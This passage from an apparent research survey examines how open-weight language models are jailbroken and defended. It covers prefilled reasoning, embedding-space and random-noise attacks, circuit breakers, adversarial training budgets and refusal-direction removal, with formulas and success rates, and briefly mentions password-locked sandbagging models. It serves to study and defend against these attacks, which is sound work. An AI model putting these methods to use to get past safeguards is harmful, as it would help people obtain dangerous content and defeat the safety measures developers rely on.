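Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the main attempt to bring recovery training to reasoning models in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. They first showed the problem by having four larger models continue from the opening 200 words of reasoning written by a model with weak safety training. The average share of safe final answers fell from about 58% to 37%.

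The researchers then trained two models by reinforcement learning, starting some of the training runs with bad reasoning. This reasoning led towards helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so the model could earn a high reward only by changing course. Including harmless requests matters because a model trained only to back out of helping may start refusing everything. With harmful reasoning prefilled, the trained models scored 24% better on safety than comparison methods. They also became more helpful on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, and held up when the researchers replaced their reasoning entirely or repeatedly reset it.

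However, both the rewards and the safety scores depended only on the final answer. If a model wrote out a dangerous procedure in its reasoning and then refused, Peng and colleagues would count it as safe, while Struppek and colleagues would count it as broken. Struppek and colleagues' stricter standard is the right one for an open-weight model.

Attackers can also prefill both the reasoning and the final answer. Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, tested this on DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model released in April 2026, with 100 harmful requests. Prefilling harmful reasoning alone never worked. A generic opening to the final answer worked 19% of the time, and the same opening after harmful reasoning worked 65% of the time. Harmful reasoning followed by an opening that matched the request worked 76% of the time.

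Brůna and colleagues suggest that the reasoning alone failed because it ended with a complete sentence, which left the model free to begin a refusal. An unfinished sentence at the start of the answer leaves much less room to refuse. Even so, the model sometimes recovered. With the generic opening alone, it broke off a harmful answer in 22% of cases. Each request got only one attempt per method, so these figures probably understate how often an attacker who can retry would succeed.

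### What the attacker gives up

A prefill can make a model less capable, especially if it skips the reasoning. Struppek and colleagues measured this by adding comparable prefills to answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. GPT-OSS 120B normally solved 96.2% of them, but with its reasoning channel empty, almost every prefill strategy lowered this by 10 to 54 percentage points. The Qwen3-Next models kept their reasoning and lost little or nothing under most strategies.

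The attacker can avoid most of this loss. Struppek and colleagues wrote a prefill tailored to the way GPT-OSS reasons, with little effort to refine it. It got harmful answers to 92.2% of requests, and the loss on MATH-500 was only 4.8 points. The harmful answers averaged 2,912 tokens, compared with 1,754 for the general strategies. A prefill tailored to Qwen3-Next Thinking succeeded on 54.8% of requests, compared with 32.4% for the best general strategy. It succeeded on 83.8% when the researchers also cut the model's reasoning short.

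To judge the quality of the answers, Struppek and colleagues compared prefilled models with their abliterated versions. The abliterated versions gave harmful answers to 98.3% of requests for GPT-OSS, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 78.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Trying every prefill gave similar rates but took 115 attempts per request, compared with five for the abliterated models.

GPT-5.2 then compared pairs of answers for clarity, completeness and depth. For GPT-OSS, it rated the prefilled model's answer better 86.9% of the time. For the two Qwen3-Next models, it rated the abliterated version's answer better 85.8% and 92.2% of the time. An attacker who cares about quality might therefore choose prefilling for one model and abliteration for another. A defence that stops only one of these attacks would leave the better one available for some models.

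Struppek and colleagues found a few misjudged answers when they checked by hand, but they did not verify the technical content. They expect most of it to be right because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. Their requests mostly called for general information, not solutions to difficult technical problems, which limits what the study shows about how much an attacker loses when the model can't reason. That loss matters little when the model only has to recall the answer, but it could matter a lot to someone who needs help with an unusual step in a synthesis.

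### Signs of progress

Struppek and colleagues report progress in newer models. GPT-OSS mostly resists prefilled reasoning, and Qwen3-Next Thinking resists the general strategies better than earlier models did. But in both cases, a tailored prefill restored much of the attack's success.

Models released since then have not improved consistently. Yang and colleagues found that a short, fixed prefill worked between 64% and 89% of the time on small versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, both from 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, showed almost no resistance in FAR.AI's test.

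Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed Anthropic model, was the most resistant model in any of these tests. It gave a full harmful answer to at most 1% of requests under every method that Brůna and colleagues tried, and Anthropic lists susceptibility to prefilling among the things it tests for. Brůna and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can fix the problem. But they could reach the model only through Anthropic's servers, so they couldn't tell how much of the resistance came from the weights. They also didn't try very long harmful prefills. Zhang and colleagues did, on an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4, which refused less than 25% of the time after 100 prefilled tokens.

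## Do circuit breakers hold against optimised input vectors?

Recovery training teaches a model to refuse after the kinds of harmful start it saw in training, so attackers can look for other kinds. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence that should work however the attack begins, because it disrupts the activations a model needs to write harmful content. In their own tests, it did well even against embedding-space attacks, which optimise the model's input vectors, but a stronger version of the same attack later succeeded on every request.

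### How the attack works

The attacker picks a target $y$, the opening of an answer that complies. In prefilling they would type this opening themselves. In an embedding-space attack they add a few free vectors after the request and adjust them until the model is likely to write the opening on its own. If $e$ stands for the request's embeddings and $e_{adv}^{t}$ for the added vectors after $t$ steps, Schwinn and colleagues compute the next step as

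$$e_{adv}^{t+1} = e_{adv}^{t} - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}(F(e \,\|\, e_{adv}^{t}),\, y)\big)$$

$F$ is the model with its weights frozen, and $\|$ means placing one set of vectors after the other. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model gives $y$ a high probability. The sign function keeps only whether each number's gradient is positive or negative, so every number moves by the same small amount $\alpha$. Schwinn and colleagues tried five ways of taking these steps and found this one the most stable.

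GCG, the text-based attack described earlier, has much the same aim but must use real tokens, so it tests many candidate swaps to change one token. An embedding-space attack adjusts all its vectors at once. The embedding-space attack produced the target opening after nine steps on average, which Schwinn and colleagues estimate is about 10,000 times faster than comparable text attacks.

An individual attack fits new vectors to each request. A universal attack looks for one set of vectors that works on many requests, by minimising the average loss over $N$ of them:

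$$\min_{e_{adv}} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(e^{i} \,\|\, e_{adv}),\, y^{i}\big)$$

Someone who has found such vectors can reuse them on new requests without optimising anything again.

Both kinds of attack worked well on ordinary chat models. With 20 added vectors, individual attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 68.5% of requests if the attacker stopped optimising as soon as the model produced the target opening. If the attacker checked the model's answers throughout the optimisation and kept any success, the figure was 100%. For Vicuna-7B, the figures were 93.3% and 97.9%.

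Schwinn and colleagues fitted universal attack vectors to a quarter of their requests and tested them on the rest. At some point in the optimisation, the vectors worked on at least 98.5% of the unseen requests for Llama 2 and at least 97.7% for Vicuna. The final vectors worked on only 66.9% to 89.7%, depending on the model and the number of vectors. Fitting the target openings too closely seems to make the attack less effective.

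These figures count answers without refusal phrases. The tests also had the model continue from the target opening, which in effect added a short prefill. The model's answers were no less fluent under the attack, by a standard measure, but Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether they were correct.

### How circuit breakers work

Zou and colleagues reason that a model has to represent harmful content internally to write it, whichever attack bypassed its refusal. If training makes those representations useless, developers need to anticipate only the kinds of harmful output they want to prevent, not every attack that might produce them.

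The method needs two datasets. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored model. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For Llama-3-8B, which already refused most harmful requests, they added refusals to the retain set so that the model would keep refusing. They also added harmful answers without the requests to the circuit breaker set, because a request might only have triggered a refusal, without producing the harmful activations they wanted to change.

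During training, each example goes through both a frozen copy of the original model and the model in training. Let $h_{orig}$ and $h_{cb}$ be the activations of the two models at a chosen layer. For harmful examples, the training minimises the rerouting loss

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{h_{orig} \cdot h_{cb}}{\|h_{orig}\|\,\|h_{cb}\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the loss pushes the harmful activations away from their old direction only until they are perpendicular to it.

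For examples in the retain set, the training minimises the distance between the old and new activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \|h_{orig} - h_{cb}\|_2$$

The total loss combines the two, with weights that change over the $T$ steps of training:

$$\mathcal{L} = c\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s + c\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

where $c$ is a constant. At the start, all the weight is on disrupting harmful activations. The weight on preserving harmless ones grows steadily, and by the last step the two are equal. The whole procedure took 20 minutes on one processor.

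The rerouting loss does not specify what the model should write in place of a harmful answer, and a circuit-broken model often produces nonsense when an attack gets it to start one. When Zou and colleagues prefilled the opening of a harmful answer, the circuit-broken model's activations moved sharply away from the original model's while the circuit-broken model was still reading the prefill.

### The original results

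Zou and colleagues tested the defence with requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests with its own judging model. They also tested Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | Cygnet |
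|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Embedding-space attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Activation attack | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% | 0.0% |

Usefulness declined only slightly. Llama-3-8B's score on a conversation benchmark fell from 8.05 to 8.00, although its refusal rate on a sample of ordinary requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

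The prefilling result is impressive because the training did not target prefilling. But the prefills were generic phrases of agreement, and Zou and colleagues noted that more specific ones can work better. The embedding result is harder to believe, because an attack that can change the embeddings by any amount should rarely fail.

### The re-test

Schwinn and Geisler used the circuit-broken Mistral and Llama models that Zou and colleagues had released, and found two weaknesses in the original attack. It used plain gradient descent, which was very sensitive to the step size, so they switched to signed gradient descent. It also initialised the added vectors from a string of one repeated letter, and the models would write the target opening and then keep repeating that letter. Schwinn and Geisler started from the embeddings of an ordinary instruction instead.

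Changing both the optimiser and the starting point raised the attack's success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama. Without separate figures for each change, it isn't clear which mattered more.

Next, they had the model answer at regular intervals during the optimisation, and counted the attack as successful if any of 20 answers was harmful. This raised the success rate to 100% on both models, about as large an increase as the first two changes produced together. Part of the increase presumably comes from having more attempts. Each answer also came from a different set of vectors, and vectors from the middle of an optimisation can work better than the final ones. The 100% figure is the relevant one for released weights, because nobody limits retries.

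Schwinn and Geisler also checked the HarmBench judge by hand. Among 20 random answers, they found one that the judge had wrongly marked as harmful, but other answers to the same request were harmful. Among 20 answers marked harmless, three were actually harmful. They concluded that the judge was probably not inflating the success rate.

The same attack also succeeded on 100% of requests for Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and an early Mistral-7B, none of which had circuit breakers. At 20 answers per request, circuit breakers therefore gave no measurable protection. They may still have slowed the attack or made the answers worse, but a test in which the attack succeeds on every request for every model can't detect either effect.

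Cygnet was not re-tested. Its 7.9% attack success rate comes from the original attack, whose weaknesses hid most of the other two models' vulnerability, so it is poor evidence that Cygnet would withstand a better attack.

### Is this attacker realistic?

Zou and colleagues called the embedding attack an "unrealistically strong threat model" when they reported their results. Schwinn and Geisler agree, rightly, that this is true for a hosted model, but they regard the attack as relevant to open-weight models, where it is realistic.

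Circuit breakers do much better against attackers who can use only text. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a model that generates strings of text to add to a request. With 200 tries per request, the model succeeded against a version of Llama 2 with circuit breakers on none of the 100 requests in one set and 10 of the 520 in another.

Even so, a more carefully designed text attack succeeds considerably more often than GCG. GCG optimises text to make a fixed opening likely, which is a poor objective against a model that can write the opening and then become incoherent. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) instead sampled the model's answers, had a judge score them and adjusted the text to make high-scoring answers more likely. Success against circuit-broken Llama-3-8B rose from 2% to 23%. It reached 50% when they guided the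 attack with harmful answers already obtained from the undefended model, though they measured this only on requests where an attack on that model had worked.

### Are the answers usable?

Geisler and colleagues noticed that circuit-broken models often began to stutter late in a harmful answer. Circuit breakers may therefore hold up by degrading the output, so that attacks get past them but produce little of use.

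*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this question. Simko and colleagues ran embedding-space attacks on 41 requests with six different settings and kept the most harmful result for each request. They scored the answers with two judges. The HarmBench judge labels each answer as harmful or not, and tends to label an answer harmful if it starts that way, even if the rest is incoherent. StrongREJECT scores how harmful each answer is, and they counted scores above 0.5 as successful attacks.

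| Version of Llama-3-8B | Success by HarmBench | Success by StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 90.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 90.2% | 29.3% |
| RepBend | 73.2% | 39.0% |
| Triplet | 65.9% | 12.2% |
| Triplet with adversarial training | 75.6% | 4.9% |

Circuit breakers still prevented most of the harm according to the stricter judge. Schwinn and Geisler's 100% may therefore overstate how useful some of the answers were, although their manual check found few errors. However, the two attacks differed, and Simko and colleagues did not collect 20 answers during each optimisation. Under the stricter judge, their best single setting reached 12.2% against circuit breakers, and choosing the best of six settings for each request raised this to 29.3%. More settings and more answers would probably raise it further.

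### Successors

The last three rows of the table are attempts to improve on circuit breakers. The rerouting loss pushes harmful activations away from their old direction but doesn't specify where they should go or keep them apart from harmless ones. RepBend, from 2025, also pulls harmful activations towards each other. In Simko and colleagues' tests, it damaged the model's other abilities, cutting its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 75% to 49%.

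Their own triplet method does both. For a harmful example with old activation $h$ and new activation $h'$, part of the loss is

$$\text{ReLU}\big(d(h', p) - d(h', h) + m\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance, $p$ is the average of the new harmful activations and $m$ is a margin. The loss reaches zero only when $h'$ is closer to $p$ than to $h$ by at least $m$. All harmful content therefore ends up in roughly the same place, which should leave the model with less detail to write from. A similar term keeps harmless activations close to their old values and away from $p$. In the adversarial version, a small added module alters the activations during training to draw out harmful answers, and the defence learns from those as well.

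The 4.9% attack success rate against this version is two requests out of 41. This result is promising, but Simko and colleagues used a general embedding-space attack that they had not designed to defeat their own loss. They warn that more attempts may lead to high success rates. The defence also worked less well on Mistral-7B.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) trained models to change how they interpret a harmful request instead of how they answer it. The training blocked the parts of the gradient that come directly from the answer, so the model had to learn to represent a disguised harmful request like one it would refuse. Easley and Farquhar varied how much of each input vector the attacker could control. The adversarial version of their method stopped more attacks when the attacker controlled the whole vector than circuit breakers did when the attacker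 controlled one thirty-second of it. They intended this attack as an upper bound on what an attacker could do. But they ran it themselves, and the re-test of circuit breakers shows how far a developer's own attack can fall short of that bound.

### Other ways past the defence

Some attacks avoid triggering circuit breakers. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) notes that attacks spread over several conversation turns work well against this defence, which Zou and colleagues designed for single exchanges.

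*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) tested the released Llama model against software that forces answers into a set format by ruling out tokens that don't fit. Circuit breakers helped when the attacker used only this method, but not when the attacker also reworded the request. The rewording seems to prevent the harmful activations from forming at first, and the format then forces the model to continue.

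Embedding-space attacks have also become simpler. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an attack that changes the vectors of the request itself. Schwinn and colleagues had avoided this because they expected it to damage the answers, but the paper reports that it did not.

Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, attacked models without optimisation. They added random noise to the request's vectors, let the model answer, and repeated this with new noise until an answer was harmful. This worked on all 100 requests in a standard set for each of six small open-weight models, usually within a minute. Without the noise, two of the models already complied with nearly every request, but Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to only 8%. An optimised embedding-space attack reached 58% on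 Llama-3.1-8B, but it had a fixed 20 attempts per request, while the noise attack sometimes had more.

The noise attack uses no gradients, so a defence that only makes gradients unhelpful would not stop it. Testing the attack on a circuit-broken model would help show whether the remaining resistance is real or comes only from unhelpful gradients, but Dubey and colleagues did not run this test.

Circuit breakers seem to resist one fixed change applied to every request better than vectors fitted to each request. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes tests on models trained to answer questions properly only when given a password. A fixed edit to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden ability in an ordinary locked model, but none in one that also had circuit breakers. The circuit-breaker model still had the ability, since it answered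 almost as well as ever with the password, and removing the small set of weights added by the circuit-breaker training turned it back into an ordinary locked model.

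## Does it matter how large a change the attacker may make?

Schwinn and Geisler broke circuit breakers using vectors with no limit on their size. Many defences, however, train a model to withstand only changes up to a set size, called a perturbation budget, and an attacker with the weights can ignore that limit. Such training can still protect the model if larger changes ruin its answers.

### Training against the worst allowed change

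Adversarial training alternates between attacking a model and repairing it. The attack looks for the change $\delta$ that hurts the current model most, and the training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model responds correctly anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $x$ the input, $y$ the correct response, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss and $\varepsilon$ the perturbation budget. Finding the true maximum is usually impractical, so developers take a few gradient steps and train against the result.

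Early attempts to train language models against attacks used text attacks such as GCG, which required a lot of computation. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) changed the token embeddings instead of the text. For each harmful request, the method takes ten gradient steps to search for small changes to the embeddings that make a particular harmful answer more likely. It then trains the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under those changes. One version also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The method took at least 299 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, an earlier method that trained against GCG.

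Xhonneux and colleagues gave each token its own budget of 0.05 to 0.1 times the average length of an embedding. When they varied the budget on one model, larger values generally made it more robust but less useful, and some settings produced robust models with no measurable usefulness. A developer therefore can't simply keep raising $\varepsilon$.

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into an early part $f$, which turns the input into activations, and a later part $g$, which turns activations into a response. The attacker's problem becomes

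$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big)$$

This attacker only tries to make the correct response less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, had the attacker aim for a specific harmful answer instead. Their attacker changed the residual stream at four layers, each with its own budget, and only at the tokens of the request. They chose the budgets by trying several values.

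On Llama-3-8B, Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with embedding-space training. Prefilling succeeded 48.8% of the time on the original model, 13.5% after refusal training alone, and 6.8% after the combined training. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

Neither budget describes an attacker the developers expected. Casper and colleagues use changes to activations to prepare a model for failures that developers haven't foreseen, and write that they are not defending against someone with access to the activations. Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether training on small vector changes would protect against text attacks, and it often did. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request, succeeded on 10% of 40 harmful requests against their version of the model Zephyr and 40% against the R2D2 version.

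The budget alone doesn't explain this protection. Two perpendicular embeddings of the same length are about 1.4 times that length apart, or 14 to 28 times the budget. Replacing a single word can therefore be a much larger change than any used in training. The protection against text attacks is an experimental finding and has to be tested separately for each kind of attack.

Developers still use these methods. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (April 2026) defines embedding-space training with the same kind of radius around each token.

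### Where the limit comes from

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that image researchers limit the attacker to small changes because they assume these leave the correct label the same. Without a limit, an attacker could repaint a cat as a dog, and a network that answered "dog" would be right.

Even for classifiers, the size of the change doesn't always matter. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malicious software, where an attacker can change as much of the program as they like if it still works and escapes detection. Similarly, an attacker with a language model's weights doesn't care whether the altered vectors look like the originals, as long as the model gives a useful answer to the harmful request.

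### A worked example

Suppose a model refuses whenever the score $w \cdot h + b$ is above zero, where $h$ is a vector of activations, $w$ is a fixed vector and $b$ is a fixed number. For some harmful request the score is 6, and $w$ has length 1.5. A change $\delta$ alters the score by $w \cdot \delta$. The most efficient attack points directly against $w$ and lowers the score by 1.5 for each unit of length, so the boundary between refusing and answering is at a distance of

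$$\frac{w \cdot h + b}{\lVert w \rVert} = \frac{6}{1.5} = 4$$

If more training doubles the score to 12 and leaves $w$ unchanged, the boundary moves to a distance of 8. The table shows the lowest score an attacker can reach with each budget.

| Attacker's budget | Lowest score, original model | Lowest score, after more training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 (refuses) | 10.5 (refuses) |
| 5 | −1.5 (answers) | 4.5 (refuses) |
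| 9 | −7.5 (answers) | −1.5 (answers) |

Both models would appear perfectly robust in a test with a budget of 1, while a budget of 5 would show a large improvement from the extra training. An attacker with no limit on the size of the change defeats both models. The extra training only makes the attacker use a longer vector, which takes no extra effort.

A higher score doesn't always mean a safer model, either. If training doubled $w$ and $b$ together, the score would also rise to 12, but the boundary would stay at 4.

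Real models are not linear, and their boundaries are curved and hard to locate. But for some simple systems, one can prove that no change within a budget will alter the result. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) does this for a small linear classifier that reads a sequence of embeddings and labels the text as toxic or safe. The proof tracks the highest and lowest scores the classifier could produce if every number in every embedding moved by at most a fixed amount. If both scores fall on the correct side of zero, no attack within the budget can succeed. Adjusting the training raised the share of examples with this guarantee from 41% to 59%. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, and it applies to a separate classifier, not to the language model itself.

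### Very large vectors

In the worked example, the attacker can lower the score as far as they like by using a longer vector. Most transformers limit this effect because they rescale the residual stream before each attention or feed-forward part reads it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its typical size:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}}$$

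where $d$ is the number of entries in the vector and $g$ holds a learned scale for each of them. Doubling $h$ leaves the result unchanged (apart from a tiny constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero), so the next part of the network responds only to the vector's direction.

When an attacker adds a very long vector, the sum points almost entirely in the attacker's direction. If the original vector has length 10 and the attacker adds a perpendicular one of length 1,000, the original makes up only about 1% of the length of the next layer's rescaled input. Later layers can't easily restore it, because the residual stream itself keeps its full length and each layer adds an output of ordinary size.

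Normalisation therefore makes extra length useless beyond a certain point, but the attacker can still choose the direction. The model has to answer harmless requests, so there must be directions in which it doesn't refuse. The attacker's challenge is to reach one of them without erasing the harmful request. Embedding-space attacks that add vectors after the request avoid much of this difficulty because they leave the request's embeddings unchanged.

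Large changes can also do damage by giving the network activations unlike any it had in training. Casper and colleagues point out that ordinary inputs can't produce every possible set of activations, so during their attacks they kept each activation between the lowest and highest values in the unattacked batch.

This damage is the only thing that might still stop an attacker who can make a change of any size. In the worked example, suppose any change longer than 7 turns the answer into nonsense. The original model is still vulnerable, because a change between 4 and 7 gets past the refusal and leaves the answer usable. After the extra training, a change must be at least 8 long to get past the refusal, and a change that long also ruins the answer. A larger margin can therefore protect the model even when the attacker has no size limit.

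For this to work in a real model, every direction the attacker might choose has to make the answer useless before it makes the refusal fail. That is demanding, because a random change may wreck the answer long before a carefully chosen one does. The evidence so far is mixed. Embedding-space attacks left ordinary chat models as fluent as before, but often produced incoherent answers from circuit-broken models.

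### Drawing out knowledge or putting it in

If there is no limit on the size of the change, an attack may also succeed too easily for us to learn much from the result. If a long enough vector can make a model write anything, a harmful answer might come from the vector rather than the model's own knowledge.

Counting bits gives a rough idea of how much information an attacker could supply. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so a prefill of 10 tokens carries at most about 170 bits. A single input vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 400 times as much.

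A model can use a surprising amount of that capacity, though not all of it. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) kept models' weights frozen and optimised one input vector to make each model reproduce a chosen text. With the right vector, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens from books with at least 99% accuracy. It did equally well on stories that appeared online after its release, so memorised training data alone can't explain the result. It also reproduced sequences of random words up to 792 tokens long. By Kuratov and colleagues' measure, one vector supplied about 4,500 to 4,900 bits of information about the text, which is around 7% of the theoretical maximum but far more than a short prefill could supply.

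An earlier study of smaller models suggests that vectors are powerful mainly because they hold so much information. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, optimised changes to the activations of a model's first few tokens, just after the embedding step. In the Pythia family of models, the attacker needed about 15 to 25 bits of control for each bit of output. By controlling the activations at one token, the attacker could dictate between 24 and 128 random output tokens about half the time. On the smallest Pythia model, an attacker who could only swap input tokens had to swap about eight to dictate one output token. Per bit of control, the two attacks were equally effective to within a factor of two.

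Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, showed how this can mislead a test. They asked models questions about fictional writers and optimised input vectors until the model gave the exact answer. A Llama 2 model that had never seen the material needed 3.07 vectors on average. One that had been trained on it needed 2.95, and versions that had then gone through unlearning needed 3.06 to 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant. A single vector could also make a model output a random string of 150 characters. When the attacker optimises for the exact answer, success therefore cannot show whether the model knew it.

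This objection is much weaker against the embedding-space attacks on refusals. The vector could hold a whole recipe, but those attacks optimise only for the opening of a compliant answer, so the optimisation has no recipe to encode. Choosing the best of 2,000 answers with a judge adds at most $\log_2 2000 \approx 11$ bits. The vectors in universal attacks also can't have contained specific answers to requests that weren't used to fit them.

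Prefilling can have this problem too. A 500-token prefill can carry up to about 8,500 bits, and if it comes from a real harmful answer, it gives the model part of that answer. Such a test can show that the model fails to stop, but researchers should judge the model's knowledge only by what it adds to the prefill. For actual misuse, supplying the answer is pointless because the attacker must already have it.

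### What added vectors can do to fixed weights

How much control added vectors can give depends on the model's weights. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) constructed a transformer that treats one input vector as a lookup table. Anyone who can choose that vector can make the transformer write any text up to a fixed length. But they designed its weights for this purpose, and ordinary training doesn't produce such weights.

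In an ordinary trained model, the added vectors have less influence. Petrov and colleagues studied prefix-tuning, which puts optimised vectors before the request at every layer. Let $t$ be an attention layer's output at some token without the prefix, and let $a$ be the share of attention that the token gives to a one-vector prefix $s$. With the prefix, the output becomes

$$t' = a\,W_V s + (1-a)\,t$$

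where $W_V$ is one of the layer's fixed weight matrices. The prefix pulls the output in a fixed direction and weakens everything else, but it can't change which words of the request get more attention than others. In one experiment, Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order. Fine-tuning could teach it to sort them in descending order, but a prefix could not. They concluded that a prefix can bring out or combine a model's existing skills but may not be able to teach it an entirely new one.

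*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, a 2025 paper, found a similar limit in a simpler setting. Optimised vectors improved the predictions of a network trained on tosses of coins with every possible bias, but could not make those predictions optimal when there were only two possible coins.

Petrov and colleagues note that the equation fails when the optimised input vectors come after the request, as they do in Schwinn and colleagues' embedding-space attack. Vectors in that position can take in information from the request, so their effect on the answer can depend on its content.

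At the other extreme, Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that added vectors can control even an untrained model. They showed how to construct vectors that make a network with one attention layer and random weights approximate any function from a broad class. Each function needs its own vectors, which Hsu and Lai calculate from examples of the function's correct outputs, so all the knowledge of the function comes from whoever chooses the vectors. The vectors also tend to get longer as the approximation improves. The network has no normalisation layer, so the proof doesn't carry over directly to standard language models.

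Limits on the size of the attacker's change offer little protection to a model that merely refuses. Such a model can already give helpful answers, and the attacker only has to elicit them. The limits matter more when the model doesn't contain the necessary knowledge, because the attacker then has to supply it.

### Reporting a bounded test

If a model resists every attack tried within a budget, that is evidence that it withstands those attacks at that budget. A proof can extend the claim to all attacks within the budget. Neither result shows that the model's weights are safe to release.

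Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack that makes a larger change than the developers say their defence can withstand doesn't refute their claim, though it may show that the defence has limited practical use. If a developer claims to protect an open-weight model without stating a limit, that claim is much broader, and an attack of any size is a fair test of it.

Reports should also explain how they measure the budget, so that readers can compare values of $\varepsilon$. A limit of 0.05 embedding lengths per token allows a combined change of 0.5 embedding lengths over 100 tokens, because the maximum combined length grows with the square root of the number of tokens. An attacker with a budget at each of four layers can also change more than one with the same budget at a single layer.

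Testing many budgets is more informative than testing one. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends this for image classifiers, plotting the share of inputs the model still handles correctly as the allowed change grows. For an open-weight language model, the curve should continue until the attack has no limit, and a second curve should show how useful the answers are at each budget. In the worked example, both versions of the model could be reported as "robust at a budget of 1". The two curves would show that the original has a range of budgets, between 4 and 7, where attacks produce usable answers, and that the retrained version has no such range.

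## Does training without the refusal direction stop activation attacks?

Adversarial training usually has to search for the most damaging changes to a model's vectors, but researchers already know that removing the refusal direction makes ordinary chat models answer most harmful requests. Some developers therefore train models to refuse even when that direction is missing. These models resist its removal much better than other models, but most of the published tests used the same kind of direction as the training.

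### Finding and removing the direction

Arditi and colleagues described the attack in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). The attacker runs the model on some harmful requests and some harmless ones, and records the residual stream just after each request, where the model is about to start its answer. At layer $\ell$, the refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

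$$r^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h^{(\ell)}(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h^{(\ell)}(x)$$

Every layer and token position gives a slightly different candidate. The attacker keeps the one that works best, meaning that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. If $\hat r$ is the chosen vector scaled to length 1, the removal is

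$$h' = h - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} h$$

The number $\hat r^{\top} h$ measures how far $h$ extends along $\hat r$. Subtracting that much of $\hat r$ from $h$ leaves a vector with no component in the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token, and tested it on 100 harmful instructions. The chat models refused nearly all of them before the removal and far fewer after it.

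The attacker doesn't have to choose how much to subtract, because the formula always removes the activation's entire component along $\hat r$. If a developer trains the model to push harmful requests further along $\hat r$, the formula subtracts correspondingly more. The attack also takes little compute, since it needs no gradients and 32 requests of each kind are enough to estimate the averages.

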